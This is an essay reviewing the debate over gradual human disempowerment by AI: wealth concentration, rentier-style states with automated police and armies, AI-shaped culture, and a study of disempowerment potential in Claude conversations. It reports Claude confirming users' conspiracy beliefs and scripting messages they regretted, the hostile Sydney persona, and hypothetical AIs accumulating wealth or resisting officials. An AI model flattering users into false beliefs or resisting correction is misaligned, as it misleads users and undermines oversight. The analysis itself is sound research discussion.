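Korinek and Suh's model has a single household that owns all the labour and all the capital. When wages collapse, this household gets much richer because it collects the returns on the machines. The collapse is a disaster only for people who own little besides their ability to work, and the model does not include them.

Davidson makes a similar point against Kulveit and colleagues. He agrees that people will stop earning wages, but he does not see why AI systems would end up with the money. If AI systems own nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. People as a whole would still receive all income, as they do now, but it would be divided very differently among them.

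Even if AI systems earned wages, he thinks competition might drive those wages down to subsistence. Suppose a copy of an AI costs $1 an hour to run and earns $3. Making more copies is profitable until each earns little more than $1, which leaves the AI with almost nothing to save. If AI wages stayed high, governments could tax more than half of them and give the money to people.

In the discussion of Davidson's essay, a critic replied that by the same reasoning, companies could never grow, because competition pushes their revenue towards their costs too. But some companies do get ahead and reinvest their profits, and AI systems might do the same. They might also avoid tax by passing off consumption as business investment. Davidson conceded that AI wages would probably not fall all the way to subsistence, but expected them to come close. The critic is right about companies, but AI systems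 can build up wealth this way only if the law lets them keep what they earn.

Davidson sees no reason why competition would force people to give AI systems property. An owner who wants the highest return can tell an AI to make as much money as it can, without any supervision, and still own the proceeds. Owners also don't have to understand the new economy, since aligned AI can invest for them.

He does not expect the result to be fair. Only a small fraction of people own much capital, and he thinks the economic argument points strongly towards concentrated wealth. This would concentrate power among fewer people, but people as a whole would not be disempowered.

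This argument has a gap, because some property has no individual owner even today. Universities and charitable foundations hold large endowments, and an organisation can be an AI system's principal. An AI that faithfully served a foundation could reinvest its income indefinitely, and the foundation's wealth would grow faster than that of families, who spend part of what they earn. Its human trustees could still decide to spend the money. If they stopped paying attention, though, a growing part of the economy would have no individual owner, even if every AI obeyed its principal and none owned anything.

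### What happened to the landowners

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge compares people who hope to live off their capital to the landed aristocrats of Europe before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics when railways and factories needed enormous investment. Yet within one or two centuries they had become minor figures, in many countries peacefully. Their capital was farmland, but the new wealth came from factories, which earned more and could expand much faster. Today's investors may likewise own assets that earn less than the new kinds of capital AI creates.

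People could try to own a little of everything through index funds, but Millidge argues that these funds mostly hold established companies, while new companies capture most of the growth in a period of upheaval. Even now, nobody can buy a share of every start-up in Silicon Valley. Successful founders often need little outside money, so outside investors get little of the gain.

If the original owners lose 1 per cent of their share of the wealth in each round of growth, the losses compound and leave them with 37 per cent after a hundred rounds. Millidge thinks they would probably lose more than half in each round, which would leave them with about 3 per cent at most after five.

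But this calculation assumes that people never regain any of the share they lose. Suppose that in each round people lose 1 per cent of their share to AI systems, while taxes return 4 per cent of the AI systems' share to people. The human share then settles at 4/(1 + 4), or 80 per cent. These rates are invented, but the example shows that a steady loss need not reduce the human share to zero.

Some readers doubted the history. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Others answered that this leaves out the families that lost their wealth to conquest, revolution or land reform. Nobles made up about 2 per cent of Europe's population in the eighteenth century, and far fewer than that live off inherited estates now.

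A bigger problem with the comparison is that the factory owners who displaced the aristocrats were working for themselves. Millidge's AI agents also work for themselves, since they build up their own capital. He wants to prevent such agents and sees little direct economic incentive to build them. One commenter imagined an industrial revolution in which aristocrats who held a given share of the capital also had the same share of industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them. With that help, they would surely have sold some land and bought railways.

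If each AI system serves its own human principal, Millidge's argument applies mainly to some owners losing out to others. It would apply to people as a whole only if AI systems could accumulate property for themselves. Even then, Millidge expects most people to live much better than they do now while their share of the economy shrinks towards zero, which would be relative disempowerment.

### Property and the power to use it

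Loyal AI does little for investors if nobody enforces their property rights, as Kulveit argued in his reply to Davidson. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does today, when all property already depends on the state. Another participant answered that people who lose their savings can still work, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. Wages partly protect people against the loss of their property, and AI would remove that protection.

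Even the very rich depend on the state to defend their wealth. *Property and Political Power* (Claassen, 2021) draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Winters's argument that oligarchs in democracies leave this to an impersonal bureaucracy instead of doing it themselves. Their safety then depends on what the state still needs from its citizens.

Secure property can also bring in money without giving its owners much say over how it is spent. Suppose, in an invented example, that people own all the shares in an AI-run company that makes a profit of 500 in a year, pays 100 in dividends and reinvests 400 in data centres and factories. All the profit belongs to the shareholders, but they decide how to spend only 20 per cent of it, and the AI decides how to spend the rest. They could direct the whole 500 whenever they liked if they could vote for a larger dividend, but with non-voting shares they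 could never direct more than the 100.

It is not necessarily bad for shareholders to make only a small share of decisions. Davidson thinks well-aligned AI could make many decisions better than people do, and that refusing to hand them over could be a grave mistake. How much shareholders could direct if they wanted to therefore matters more than how much they direct in a typical year.

Kulveit's example of income without a say is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, which descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. The king once had a lot of say over the duties and could spend the money, but now he has very little say over either. A commenter objected that kings did not lose their power gradually and unnoticed. Charles I was beheaded after he defied Parliament, and later kings gave way partly because they feared the same fate.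 The tax authority is therefore a good example of money collected in someone else's name, but not of power lost unnoticed.

### Anthropic's shares

The commenter who answered on Kulveit's behalf also pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their AI advisers were. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since weakened this reply by selling shares to the public in November 2026. Even before that, people who owned shares in Amazon or Google had a small indirect stake, because both companies hold Anthropic stock. But ordinary investors could buy shares directly only after the company had already raised $141 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

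Their shares also carry very little control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | Yes | One per share, up to 49.9% in total |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% on most matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
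| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires them |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

The trust's trustees have no financial interest in the company, and their task is to help balance profit against its stated public purpose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes a warning from the filing that Class A shareholders can seldom change the result of a vote. A small exception is that if most of the co-founders cannot agree on how to use their single Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's.

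For someone with a hundred shares this makes almost no difference, since a hundred votes would never have decided anything. The loss is greater for pension funds and other large investors, who in an ordinary company could together outvote the management. Anthropic's public shareholders are in much the same position as the non-voting shareholders in the example above. They own a share of the profits but cannot insist that it be paid to them.

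Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, and notes that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. This is good evidence for Davidson's prediction that power will concentrate, but it is no evidence that AI systems are taking decisions away from people. It is also unclear whether public shareholders would use extra votes to benefit anyone but themselves.

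Anthropic's structure is unusual in its details, but many companies now separate votes from profits. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, showing that 41 per cent of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes of stock have outperformed comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. Large investors have fought such arrangements for years, but many people will evidently choose to give up a say in exchange for a good return.

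### Compulsory endowments

Davidson suggests a way to spread ownership before wages disappear. The state would tax AI and give everyone some of the money, which they would be legally required to invest. They could spend only the interest. Everyone would then have an income from capital, and the state would not have to redistribute money every year.

The proposal's main advantage over a basic income is that the endowments would be harder to take away. A government can cut a benefit by leaving it out of the next budget, but it would have to confiscate everyone's investments to cancel the endowments, and voters would be more likely to notice that. The endowments would still depend on the state to enforce property rights, as all investments do.

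The rule about interest needs to change, however. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, capital eventually earns about 40 per cent a year after depreciation, while the economy grows by 18 per cent. Someone with an endowment of 100 who spent all the interest would receive 40 a year. But after 20 years the economy would be about 27 times larger, so the endowment's share of it would have fallen to less than 4 per cent of what it was. To keep up, the owner would have to reinvest 18 of every 40 earned and spend only 22. These growth rates may be far too high, but the same problem arises at any rate of growth. A law that allows people to spend all their interest protects them from poverty but does not prevent relative disempowerment.

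Endowments might also give people little political power. Claassen argues that property gives its owners political power only if they are free to decide how to invest it. People with a locked endowment could spend the interest as they liked, but they could not use the principal to start a newspaper or a rival company. The lock would protect some people from soon losing everything to bad luck or clever salesmen. A compromise would be to let people choose among many investments and vote the shares they own, or have a loyal AI vote for them. Even then, they would gain little power if most of the available shares were like Anthropic's Class A.

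*Capital Gains*, a paper from the Institute for Public Policy Research (a British think tank), proposes a Citizens' Wealth Fund that would give the public a share of corporate and other assets. A single fund could cast its votes as a block, which millions of separate endowments could not easily do, but whoever ran the fund would become very powerful. The paper also recommends trusts that give employees majority ownership of their companies. These could spread wealth now, but would do little for people who enter the economy after companies have stopped hiring.

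People are in the best position to demand endowments while companies still need their work. A national scheme would leave out most of the world, because few countries have large AI companies to tax.

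## A state that no longer needs its citizens' taxes or service

Taxes on AI, compulsory endowments and public wealth funds depend on a government willing to maintain them. Kulveit and colleagues think governments look after their citizens largely because they need them as taxpayers, as soldiers and police, and as officials who apply the law. They draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed states to become more responsive. Even autocracies had to invest in education, which helped produce democracy in South Korea and Taiwan after two generations.

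One participant in the discussion of Davidson's essay noted that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large part of their population, and attributed this to people's economic usefulness. AI could end that usefulness, along with the state's other needs for its citizens, even if every AI system does exactly what the state asks.

### Taxes

Modern governments raise most of their money by taxing what people earn and buy. Korinek and Lockwood (2025), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, warn that AI may gradually erode both sources. When AI first displaces workers, governments may rely mainly on consumption taxes. But as autonomous AI systems take over more of the economy, human consumption may also shrink as a tax base.

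Even while consumption taxes last, they may not make the state depend on people. For example, if the state pays each citizen 100 a year and takes back 20 in sales tax, the citizen still pays tax but costs the treasury a net 80. People who live on dividends would pay tax with money that didn't come from the state, but the state could collect the same amount by taxing companies before they pay shareholders.

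An honest AI adviser could lead a finance ministry to spend less on citizens just by calculating returns correctly. Suppose a child's schooling and health care cost the state 100 and later bring in 150 in tax. The ministry gains by paying for them, even if ministers don't care about children. If AI will do the child's future job and the expected tax falls to 10, the adviser will report that data centres are a better investment. Ministers would then have no financial reason to pay for schools, though they might still do so out of kindness or to win votes.

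### Soldiers and police

Even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services. A government cannot treat its security forces, or the population they come from, too badly, because the forces could overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else did. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders.

Automation could make an order to fire on a crowd much more likely to be carried out. Suppose, for illustration, that the order has to pass through ten officers, each with a 10 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is about 35 per cent. If one such officer controls a fleet of armed drones instead, the chance that the order is carried out rises to 90 per cent. Real officers influence one another, so either refusal or obedience can spread quickly through an army. But drones that work perfectly will refuse only if somebody has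 designed them to.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to help governments predict unrest and stop it before it becomes serious. People would then lose revolution as a last resort, and governments would have less reason to make concessions to avoid one.

Automated forces would be dangerous for governments too. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that if somebody claimed on the radio today to be the new president, people could ring soldiers they knew to check. If a few administrators controlled a robot army, neither the public nor the government could easily tell who was in charge. Leaders therefore have a selfish reason to require several people to authorise any use of force. They could also insist on machines that refuse illegal orders, which would replace some of the protection that human soldiers provide, although somebody would still have to decide which orders were illegal.

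### Officials and judges

Officials often soften the law when they apply it. If a new rule stops benefits for anyone who misses an appointment, a clerk may ignore it for a woman who was in hospital. If enough clerks do the same, ministers will probably hear that the rule is bad. An AI system could apply the rule to every claimant in the country on its first day. A loyal system would warn the minister about hospital patients, but if the minister insisted, it would stop their benefits too.

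A clerk who can bend a rule to help a sick woman can also bend it to favor a cousin, so people are not always better off with human clerks. Kulveit and colleagues accept that automated government might reduce crime and petty corruption and run public services more efficiently. They worry more about AI that both drafts and interprets laws. The law might become so complicated that people could not understand or challenge it without AI, and anyone reviewing an AI's decision might need another AI to explain it. They suggest tracking the complexity of legislation as a rough measure of how well people can still follow it.

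Davidson sees little wrong with politicians taking legal advice from AI if the AI is well aligned. He thinks many oversight problems are real but could be fixed by giving everyone a personal AI representative.

### What oil money does to governments

States funded by oil are the closest historical comparison, because they can cover their spending without taxing their citizens much. Political scientists call them rentier states. In economist Hazem Beblawi's influential definition, foreigners pay most of the rent, the money goes directly to the state, and only a few people take part in producing it. The ruler can then keep taxes low, spend generously and buy off opponents. Smith and Waldner recount in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that earlier scholars summed up the result as "no representation without taxation".

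Most of the research supports some version of this. Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed dozens of studies and concluded that oil helps autocracies survive. No country with a high income from oil and gas had successfully become democratic since 1960. The effect on countries that are already democratic is much less clear, partly because few of them have a lot of oil. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that more oil went with less democracy, although the relationship varied considerably by region and institutions.

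Oil-rich countries might have been autocratic even without oil. To account for this, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used data going back to 1800 and controlled for lasting differences between countries. Oil's harmful effect on democracy then disappeared or even reversed. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that one should not expect much effect before the 1970s, because foreign companies took most of the profit until governments nationalised their oil industries in that decade. When they allowed the effect to change after 1980, it reappeared in Haber and Menaldo's own data.

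*The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate* (Lall, 2017) found that researchers also disagreed because their samples overrepresented democracies. Dictatorships publish fewer statistics, and researchers usually drop any observation with a missing figure. Lall reanalysed seven studies, using the available data to estimate the missing figures, and found that oil had harmed democracy, but only since the nationalisations. This timing fits the rentier explanation, because the harm began when the state started to receive most of the oil money.

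Conversely, countries seem to become more democratic as their oil runs down. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries where production had fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 were more democratic. They had also improved relative to the general trend, so the worldwide spread of democracy does not explain the whole change.

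Smith and Waldner still doubt that there is a general resource curse. They think it applies overwhelmingly to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They also think the small Gulf principalities distort the statistics through survivorship bias, because the sample includes states that lasted and leaves out those that did not. After correcting for this, they find no evidence of a curse, and they think oil may have helped some new democracies survive. The United States and Canada remained democratic during their resource booms. Oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela, and Mexico and Indonesia democratised while they were major producers. But Mexico does not contradict Ross's observation, because he measures oil income per person and regards Mexico's as modest.

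Local studies are more useful for judging whether taxpayers watch their governments more closely. Ross describes a field experiment in the Indonesian district of Blora, where a taxation treatment led people to monitor officials more, but a windfall treatment did not. In Brazil, when towns got 10 per cent more windfall-like money from the federal government, random audits uncovered more corruption there, by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the candidates for mayor were less educated. Brazil held elections throughout, so money from elsewhere can apparently make elected politicians worse without ending democracy.

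Countries with strong democratic institutions may be able to resist this effect. *Oil discoveries and democracy* reports no significant change in India or Colombia, which were already highly democratic when their oil discoveries peaked. Across all the countries studied that had such a peak, democracy ended up on average 8 per cent lower than the estimated level without it. However, Lall's reanalysis indicates that since 1980 oil and other non-tax revenue have destabilised democracies as well as prolonged dictatorships.

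### How AI money would differ

A government would find it harder to depend on AI companies for revenue than on oil wells. AI companies have to keep improving their products to stay ahead of competitors, so a government that took too much from them, or ran them badly, would soon have less to take. Their profits also go to private owners first. Ross cites a study of five oil-rich former Soviet countries, which concluded that oil weakened state institutions only where the government dominated the industry.

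Private ownership would not necessarily help ordinary citizens, though. A government that gets most of its money from a few AI companies has to listen to their owners, much as governments once listened to taxpayers in general. This would concentrate power in the hands of those owners.

Greater wealth might do more to protect democracy. Michael Herb, another political scientist, suggested that the higher incomes oil brings might cancel out its harm to democracy, since richer countries tend to be more democratic. Later researchers thought the harm outweighed the benefit. AI could make countries far richer than oil did. But if wealth supports democracy mainly because rich countries have needed educated workers, wealth produced by machines will not have the same effect.

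AI could also do more damage than oil, because an oil-rich ruler still needs people to serve as police, soldiers and clerks. Such a ruler shares the money partly because the public might otherwise revolt. A ruler with automated forces that can put down any revolt could keep it. Production from an oil field also declines eventually, but revenue from AI might keep growing, so the recovery that Andersen, Hamang and Ross found might never come.

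### Redistribution and the shifted burden

Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income is the obvious remedy if people can no longer earn wages, but it gives the state economic power over its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues object that it also makes people rely on the state instead of the economy for protection, at a time when the state is losing its own reasons to serve them.

In an illustrative example, a worker earns 100, pays 30 in tax and keeps 70. If all workers strike, the state loses 30 for each of them. After automation, the state collects 200 per person from AI companies and pays each person 140. People now have twice as much income, but they have no work to withhold. The state loses no revenue if they protest, and it saves 140 for each protester whose payments it suspends. This could happen without rivalry between states, but military and economic rivalry would give governments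 another reason to spend the money elsewhere.

Duvenaud expects politics to become much less stable. If a basic income is people's only income, he told 80,000 Hours, they can get ahead only by persuading the government to give their group more, and many may become full-time activists. Governments would be under constant pressure from whichever group was winning, and would look for ways to make citizens less powerful. This is speculative, and people who live comfortably might prefer to spend their time on other things. But if Duvenaud is right, a government that no longer has a reason to help its citizens would also have a reason to weaken them.

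Elected governments are usually very reluctant to cut pensions because pensioners vote, even though most pensioners cannot threaten to strike and many depend on the state for much of their income. This suggests that votes alone might protect everyone else if the state no longer needed their taxes or service. But pensioners live alongside workers whom the state still needs, and those workers hope to draw a pension themselves one day. No country has yet tested how well votes protect people when hardly anyone has anything else to bargain with.

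### Whom the government's AI serves

Davidson finds much of this argument about ordinary citizens persuasive, but expects presidents and ministers to keep their power because the state's AI would work for them.

Kulveit replied that it matters a great deal whom the AI is aligned to. If the American government's systems serve the government as an institution, he expects a state in which no human has much real power and officials rubber-stamp what the systems propose. He thinks the people nominally in charge of large organisations are often already closer to being the organisations' servants. If the systems serve the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship, which he expects both the state and its citizens to resist.

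Rubber-stamping could begin with sensible decisions. A hypothetical minister receives 300 recommendations a month from her department's AI. At first she reads them all carefully and rejects ten, but eight of those rejections turn out badly and the newspapers blame her. A year later she reads only the summaries, and after five years she would struggle to explain what most of her department does, though she can still reject any recommendation.

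Kulveit expects people to resist personal rule, which is harder to reconcile with the rest of his argument. It is unclear how they would resist once citizens can no longer strike, soldiers can no longer refuse orders and officials no longer run the agencies. They might succeed if a president tried to establish personal rule early, while the state still needed them. Duvenaud thinks the most likely outcome is that people lose influence gradually until much of the military is automated, and a coup or some new kind of cartel government then quickly follows. In that case, gradual disempowerment would create the conditions for power concentration.

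Davidson asked why the people in office would not see this coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI that served the state would not pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people.

Part of the answer to Davidson's first question is that perhaps no single official has the authority. Sensible lawmakers would make it difficult for a president to rewrite the goals of the army's AI, so that a president could not easily turn the army against everyone else. The same safeguard would make the system harder to correct when it drifted. Legislatures could still amend the law or the constitution, and an honest AI would tell legislators how rarely they overruled it and help them draft a new law if they asked. Kulveit's case is weak here unless the officials do not want to take decisions back, or the AI resists when they try. An AI that resisted would be misaligned by almost any standard.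 Officials who leave decisions to the AI simply because they are content with the results have not yet lost the power they delegated.

Davidson's other question is harder to answer in general, because it depends on what governments choose to buy. An AI that served a democratic constitution would have to protect elections and civil liberties, so citizens might do quite well. But a tax office is likely to want a system that collects more tax, and a police force one that reduces crime. Both systems could succeed without anybody paying attention to their combined effect on the constitution.

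Kulveit's two cases leave out a middle course. The army's AI could obey the president only within limits set by the legislature and interpreted by the courts, as human officers are meant to do now. This would divide control among several principals, none of whom could use the system for personal rule without the others. It would work much less well if judges had come to rely on the same AI to interpret the law.

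### What happened to the British monarchy

Kulveit doubts that formal power will continue to bring real power, citing Britain, where the government does many things in the King's name. The King can still refuse to approve a bill, but no British monarch has done so since 1708. A president who approved whatever the government's AI recommended might likewise keep every legal power but rarely decide anything.

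But kings lost much of their power by force, rather than by signing it away. The commenter who raised the execution of Charles I pointed out that James II also defied Parliament, and lost his throne to a successor who accepted tighter limits. Unpopular taxes then helped to provoke a revolution in America, and the French executed Louis XVI. British kings gave up most of their remaining power peacefully only after these events. The commenter thought the equivalent would be for AI systems to seize some countries by force and for the rest to surrender peacefully. That would be much closer to the abrupt takeover that Kulveit and colleagues wanted to distinguish from their own scenario.

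Another participant argued that medieval kings never had as much power as they claimed. They depended on the lords, who tolerated a king because the royal court settled their disputes. If the lords disliked a king enough, they could remove him. This supports Kulveit's point that formal authority is a poor guide to who makes the decisions. But the objection about violence remains unanswered, and Britain is better evidence that unused powers decay once the fighting is over.

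Parliament could threaten Charles I because he depended on others for money and soldiers. He recalled it in 1640 when he could not otherwise pay for a war against the Scots, and when civil war came he needed men who were willing to fight for him. A ruler with revenue from AI companies and an army of obedient machines would have neither problem. The comparison therefore supports Kulveit's fear that citizens will lose their hold over the state, but it also supports Davidson's prediction that the people at the top will keep theirs.

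## A culture produced and passed on by AI

A ruler who no longer needed her citizens would still get her ideas from the people and media around her. If AI supplied most of those ideas, it could change what rulers want as well as what citizens want. Even rulers might therefore lose influence through culture.

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, to cover beliefs, customs and values as well as art and media. They treat it as something that evolves. Ideas compete, and those that people copy most become more common.

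### Ideas that needed people

Some ideas, such as recipes, currencies and ways of settling disputes, spread because they help the people who adopt them. Others spread by force or because people have weaknesses that make them easy to win over. But every idea has needed people to hold it and pass it on, so beliefs that ruined a community tended to disappear when the community lost out to its neighbours. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex even within marriage, could gain members only through conversion and adoption, and have almost died out.

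This safeguard stopped the worst ideas from outliving the people they harmed, but it was always weak because it protected communities better than individuals. A belief that made people miserable could survive for centuries if it also gave them a stronger army.

If machines grow the food, run the factories and do the fighting, a country could adopt beliefs that leave its people childless or miserable and still outcompete its neighbours. Rivalry between countries would then no longer eliminate such beliefs. Davidson, who rejects much of the 2025 paper, agrees with it on this point and finds cultural change more frightening as a result.

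### What changes when AI takes part

Printing presses and video cameras changed how ideas spread, but people still wrote the books and made the films. AI could eventually do all of this work. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) describes three ways AI might displace people. It could produce stories, music and analysis more cheaply than people do, choose which ideas reach an audience, and take the place of the friends, teachers and therapists with whom people work out what they value. Sahoo considers the last of these the most profound.

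Many people will welcome a culture produced by AI, because AI can easily give them unlimited patience and affection, which hardly anyone gets from other people. Once enough of social life runs through AI, even people who dislike it will miss out on a lot by avoiding it.

When AI systems create, pass on and choose ideas, an idea can spread because it suits AI, such as by being easy for models to understand. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) therefore predicts that AI will change how culture evolves as well as how fast. People can still limit the spread of such ideas while it depends on people adopting them. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) argues that people adopt a strategy discovered by AI only if they can learn it and see that it works. Ideas that AI systems pass to each other do not have to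 meet these conditions.

Faster cultural change could be dangerous even if human tastes still decided which ideas spread. Suppose a society needs 30 years to learn how to resist a harmful ideology. If a new one appears every 50 years, the society can deal with each before the next arrives. If AI produces a new one every five years, the society will always be struggling with about six at a time. But AI could also shorten the 30 years, just as automatic filters helped with spam email. Kulveit and colleagues say little about why AI would speed up harmful ideas more than the defences against them.

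They compare the milder outcome to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Indigenous artists have better tools than ever and can reach more people, but their cultures have little influence in the states where they live. Human culture could likewise flourish while AI set the direction of society. In the worst case, people would no longer understand the culture around them, and AI systems would use them as a resource in cultural battles.

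### The Sydney persona

The paper gives one small example of an idea that suits machines. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes called itself Sydney and became moody, defensive and occasionally hostile. Fascinated users posted their conversations online, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data for later models. Models from other companies would then act like Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

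This is very weak evidence. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the harm was small, and AI companies now usually adjust their models so that customers don't encounter the Sydney personality. People also did most of the spreading, because they enjoyed the story. A model that imitates Sydney when prompted may be no different from one that imitates Sherlock Holmes. But the episode shows that a personality can pass from one company's AI to another's without anyone planning it. It would be much more worrying if a personality kept spreading after people had lost interest and companies had tried to remove it.

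### Who decides what people want?

Davidson doubts that culture will become hostile to human interests as long as people have much more money than AI systems do. AI may produce nearly everything people read and watch, but it will have to satisfy human customers. Some of what it produces will exploit their weaknesses, as he thinks TikTok already does. But he expects the victims to visibly do badly and lose status, while people who choose things that help them flourish do well and others copy them. He also expects the survival instinct to make ideologies that favour human extinction unpopular. He does not consider this argument conclusive.

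Kulveit replied that economists tend to treat people's preferences as given, whereas culture largely creates them. Whoever produces most of the culture can therefore shape demand. As an example, he said that a group of anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan with very little money influences right-wing discussion on Twitter in the United States, and even the opinions of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer than they are.

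*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that human preferences also shape how machines behave. Davidson made a similar point in answer to Kulveit, arguing that people would own the AI systems that produce culture and so would still control what forms their preferences. The commenter who spoke for Kulveit asked why, in that case, people already produce clickbait. Shareholders may dislike what their company publishes but still want the profits.

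Davidson's argument works well against ideas that soon make their followers ill, poor or lonely, since others can see the damage, but less well when the harm comes later or falls on everyone. One of the paper's authors worries most about the spread of the belief that it is good to hand power to AI as quickly as possible. An executive who acts on this belief may get richer than colleagues who do not. People who copy the successful would then copy the belief, however much money they had.

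Davidson describes something similar when he tries to make the best case for the paper. People like to think they are doing right, so those who profit from handing over control may decide that AI deserves to inherit the world, or that the distant future does not matter. He accepts that culture could change radically but finds a change this large unlikely, partly because cultures often change when an older generation dies, which he does not expect to happen this time. A critic answered that old people usually lose their influence long before they die, as they stop working and lose touch. If so, longer lives would be little protection in an economy where nobody works.

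Sahoo thinks cultural loss can also go unnoticed. People notice when they lose a job, but they may not notice that AI has changed their values, because they will judge the change by their new values. This is plausible but hard to test, since even contented people could count as evidence for it. Sahoo proposes an index based on how much of popular culture people create and select, how much they interact with one another, and how diverse the culture is. This would measure participation in culture, but not whether the culture serves people well. A more direct test would be to pay some regular users to stop using AI for a few months and see whether they still wanted the same things.

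### Could one per cent of the content be enough?

Another commenter on Davidson's essay pointed out that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire even though he was hostile to it. The few writers who were as witty as Voltaire did not support the court either. AI would make witty writing easy to produce. Even if groups who want people to keep power funded 1 per cent of all content and groups who want AI to have it funded 99 per cent, both might produce content that is about as engaging as content can be. Readers could then choose the side they found more appealing.

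How much a spending advantage matters depends on how soon extra spending stops making content much more engaging. Suppose a side that spends *s* reaches a fraction *s*/(*s* + *k*) of the greatest possible engagement, where *k* is the spending needed to get halfway. In an invented example, one side spends 10 and the other 990. If *k* is 0.1, the smaller side reaches 99 per cent of the maximum and the larger side nearly 100, so the difference in spending hardly matters. If *k* is 100, they reach 9 per cent and 91 per cent.

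Readers also have to come across the content. A feed that picked items at random would show them the smaller side's work once in every hundred items, however good it was. Control over recommendations may therefore matter more than a share of production. The objection also assumes that people will keep finding pro-human ideas appealing, which Kulveit doubts. The commenter was also hopeful because Voltaire succeeded partly by being right about many things. AI writers who had to compete freely might persuade people to give up power only if that were the right choice.

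### What people ask Claude for

There is now some evidence about how AI affects its users' beliefs and values. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1,499,397 randomly chosen conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment.

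Under one definition, people are "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. For example, suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into putting economic needs above a forest she values, or draft a public comment for her that misstates her views. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so a sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered.

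The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for this kind of harm. By their definition, even a visit to an excellent doctor has this potential, because the doctor controls access to medicines and much of what the patient knows about her illness.

A small Claude model first discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and left 110,233. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these on a scale from "none" to "severe". Anthropic published these approximate rates, as a share of all conversations:

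| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Inauthentic value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions that do not fit the user's values | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

To check the method, a person rated 50 conversations on these three scales and four others covering risk factors such as emotional attachment to the AI. Claude's rating matched the person's 74 per cent of the time and was within one level 96 per cent of the time. The second figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because a rater who always chose "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe".

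Severe cases are so rare that small errors can greatly distort their measured rate. If Claude wrongly gave a "severe" rating for false beliefs to one conversation in 2,000, these mistakes would be about two thirds of the severe cases in that row. A test on 50 conversations cannot rule this out. In the other direction, the first filter discarded about 12 per cent of the moderate and severe cases in a separate check. Sharma and colleagues warn that their rates are not precise. But at a rate of about 1 in 1,300, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 severe cases daily.

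About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of disempowerment (9.5 per cent in Anthropic's own chart), compared with less than 1 per cent of conversations on software development. In some of the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were the victims of elaborate plots, called their partners "toxic", or wrote their romantic messages word for word. Users generally asked for this and seldom objected.

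About 720 conversations contained signs that someone had adopted a false belief, and about 270 contained signs that someone had acted against their own values. The people in the second group had typically sent a message that Claude wrote and then regretted it, and some told Claude, "It wasn't me." The true numbers are probably higher, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went wrong.

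The researchers also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave better than average ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Ratings were below average where people seemed to have acted on Claude's moral judgements or scripts, but stayed high where they had adopted false beliefs. This is a problem for Davidson's argument, because people may learn to avoid an adviser whose advice ends a relationship, but they have no reason to avoid one who misleads them in ways they enjoy.

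Training AI directly on such ratings might produce more of this behaviour. The researchers tested the kind of model companies use to score answers during training, using 360 prompts designed to invite harmful replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not make this behaviour much more or less common.

In the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. A shift towards riskier topics explains only part of the rise. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving feedback, and the researchers could not tell which.

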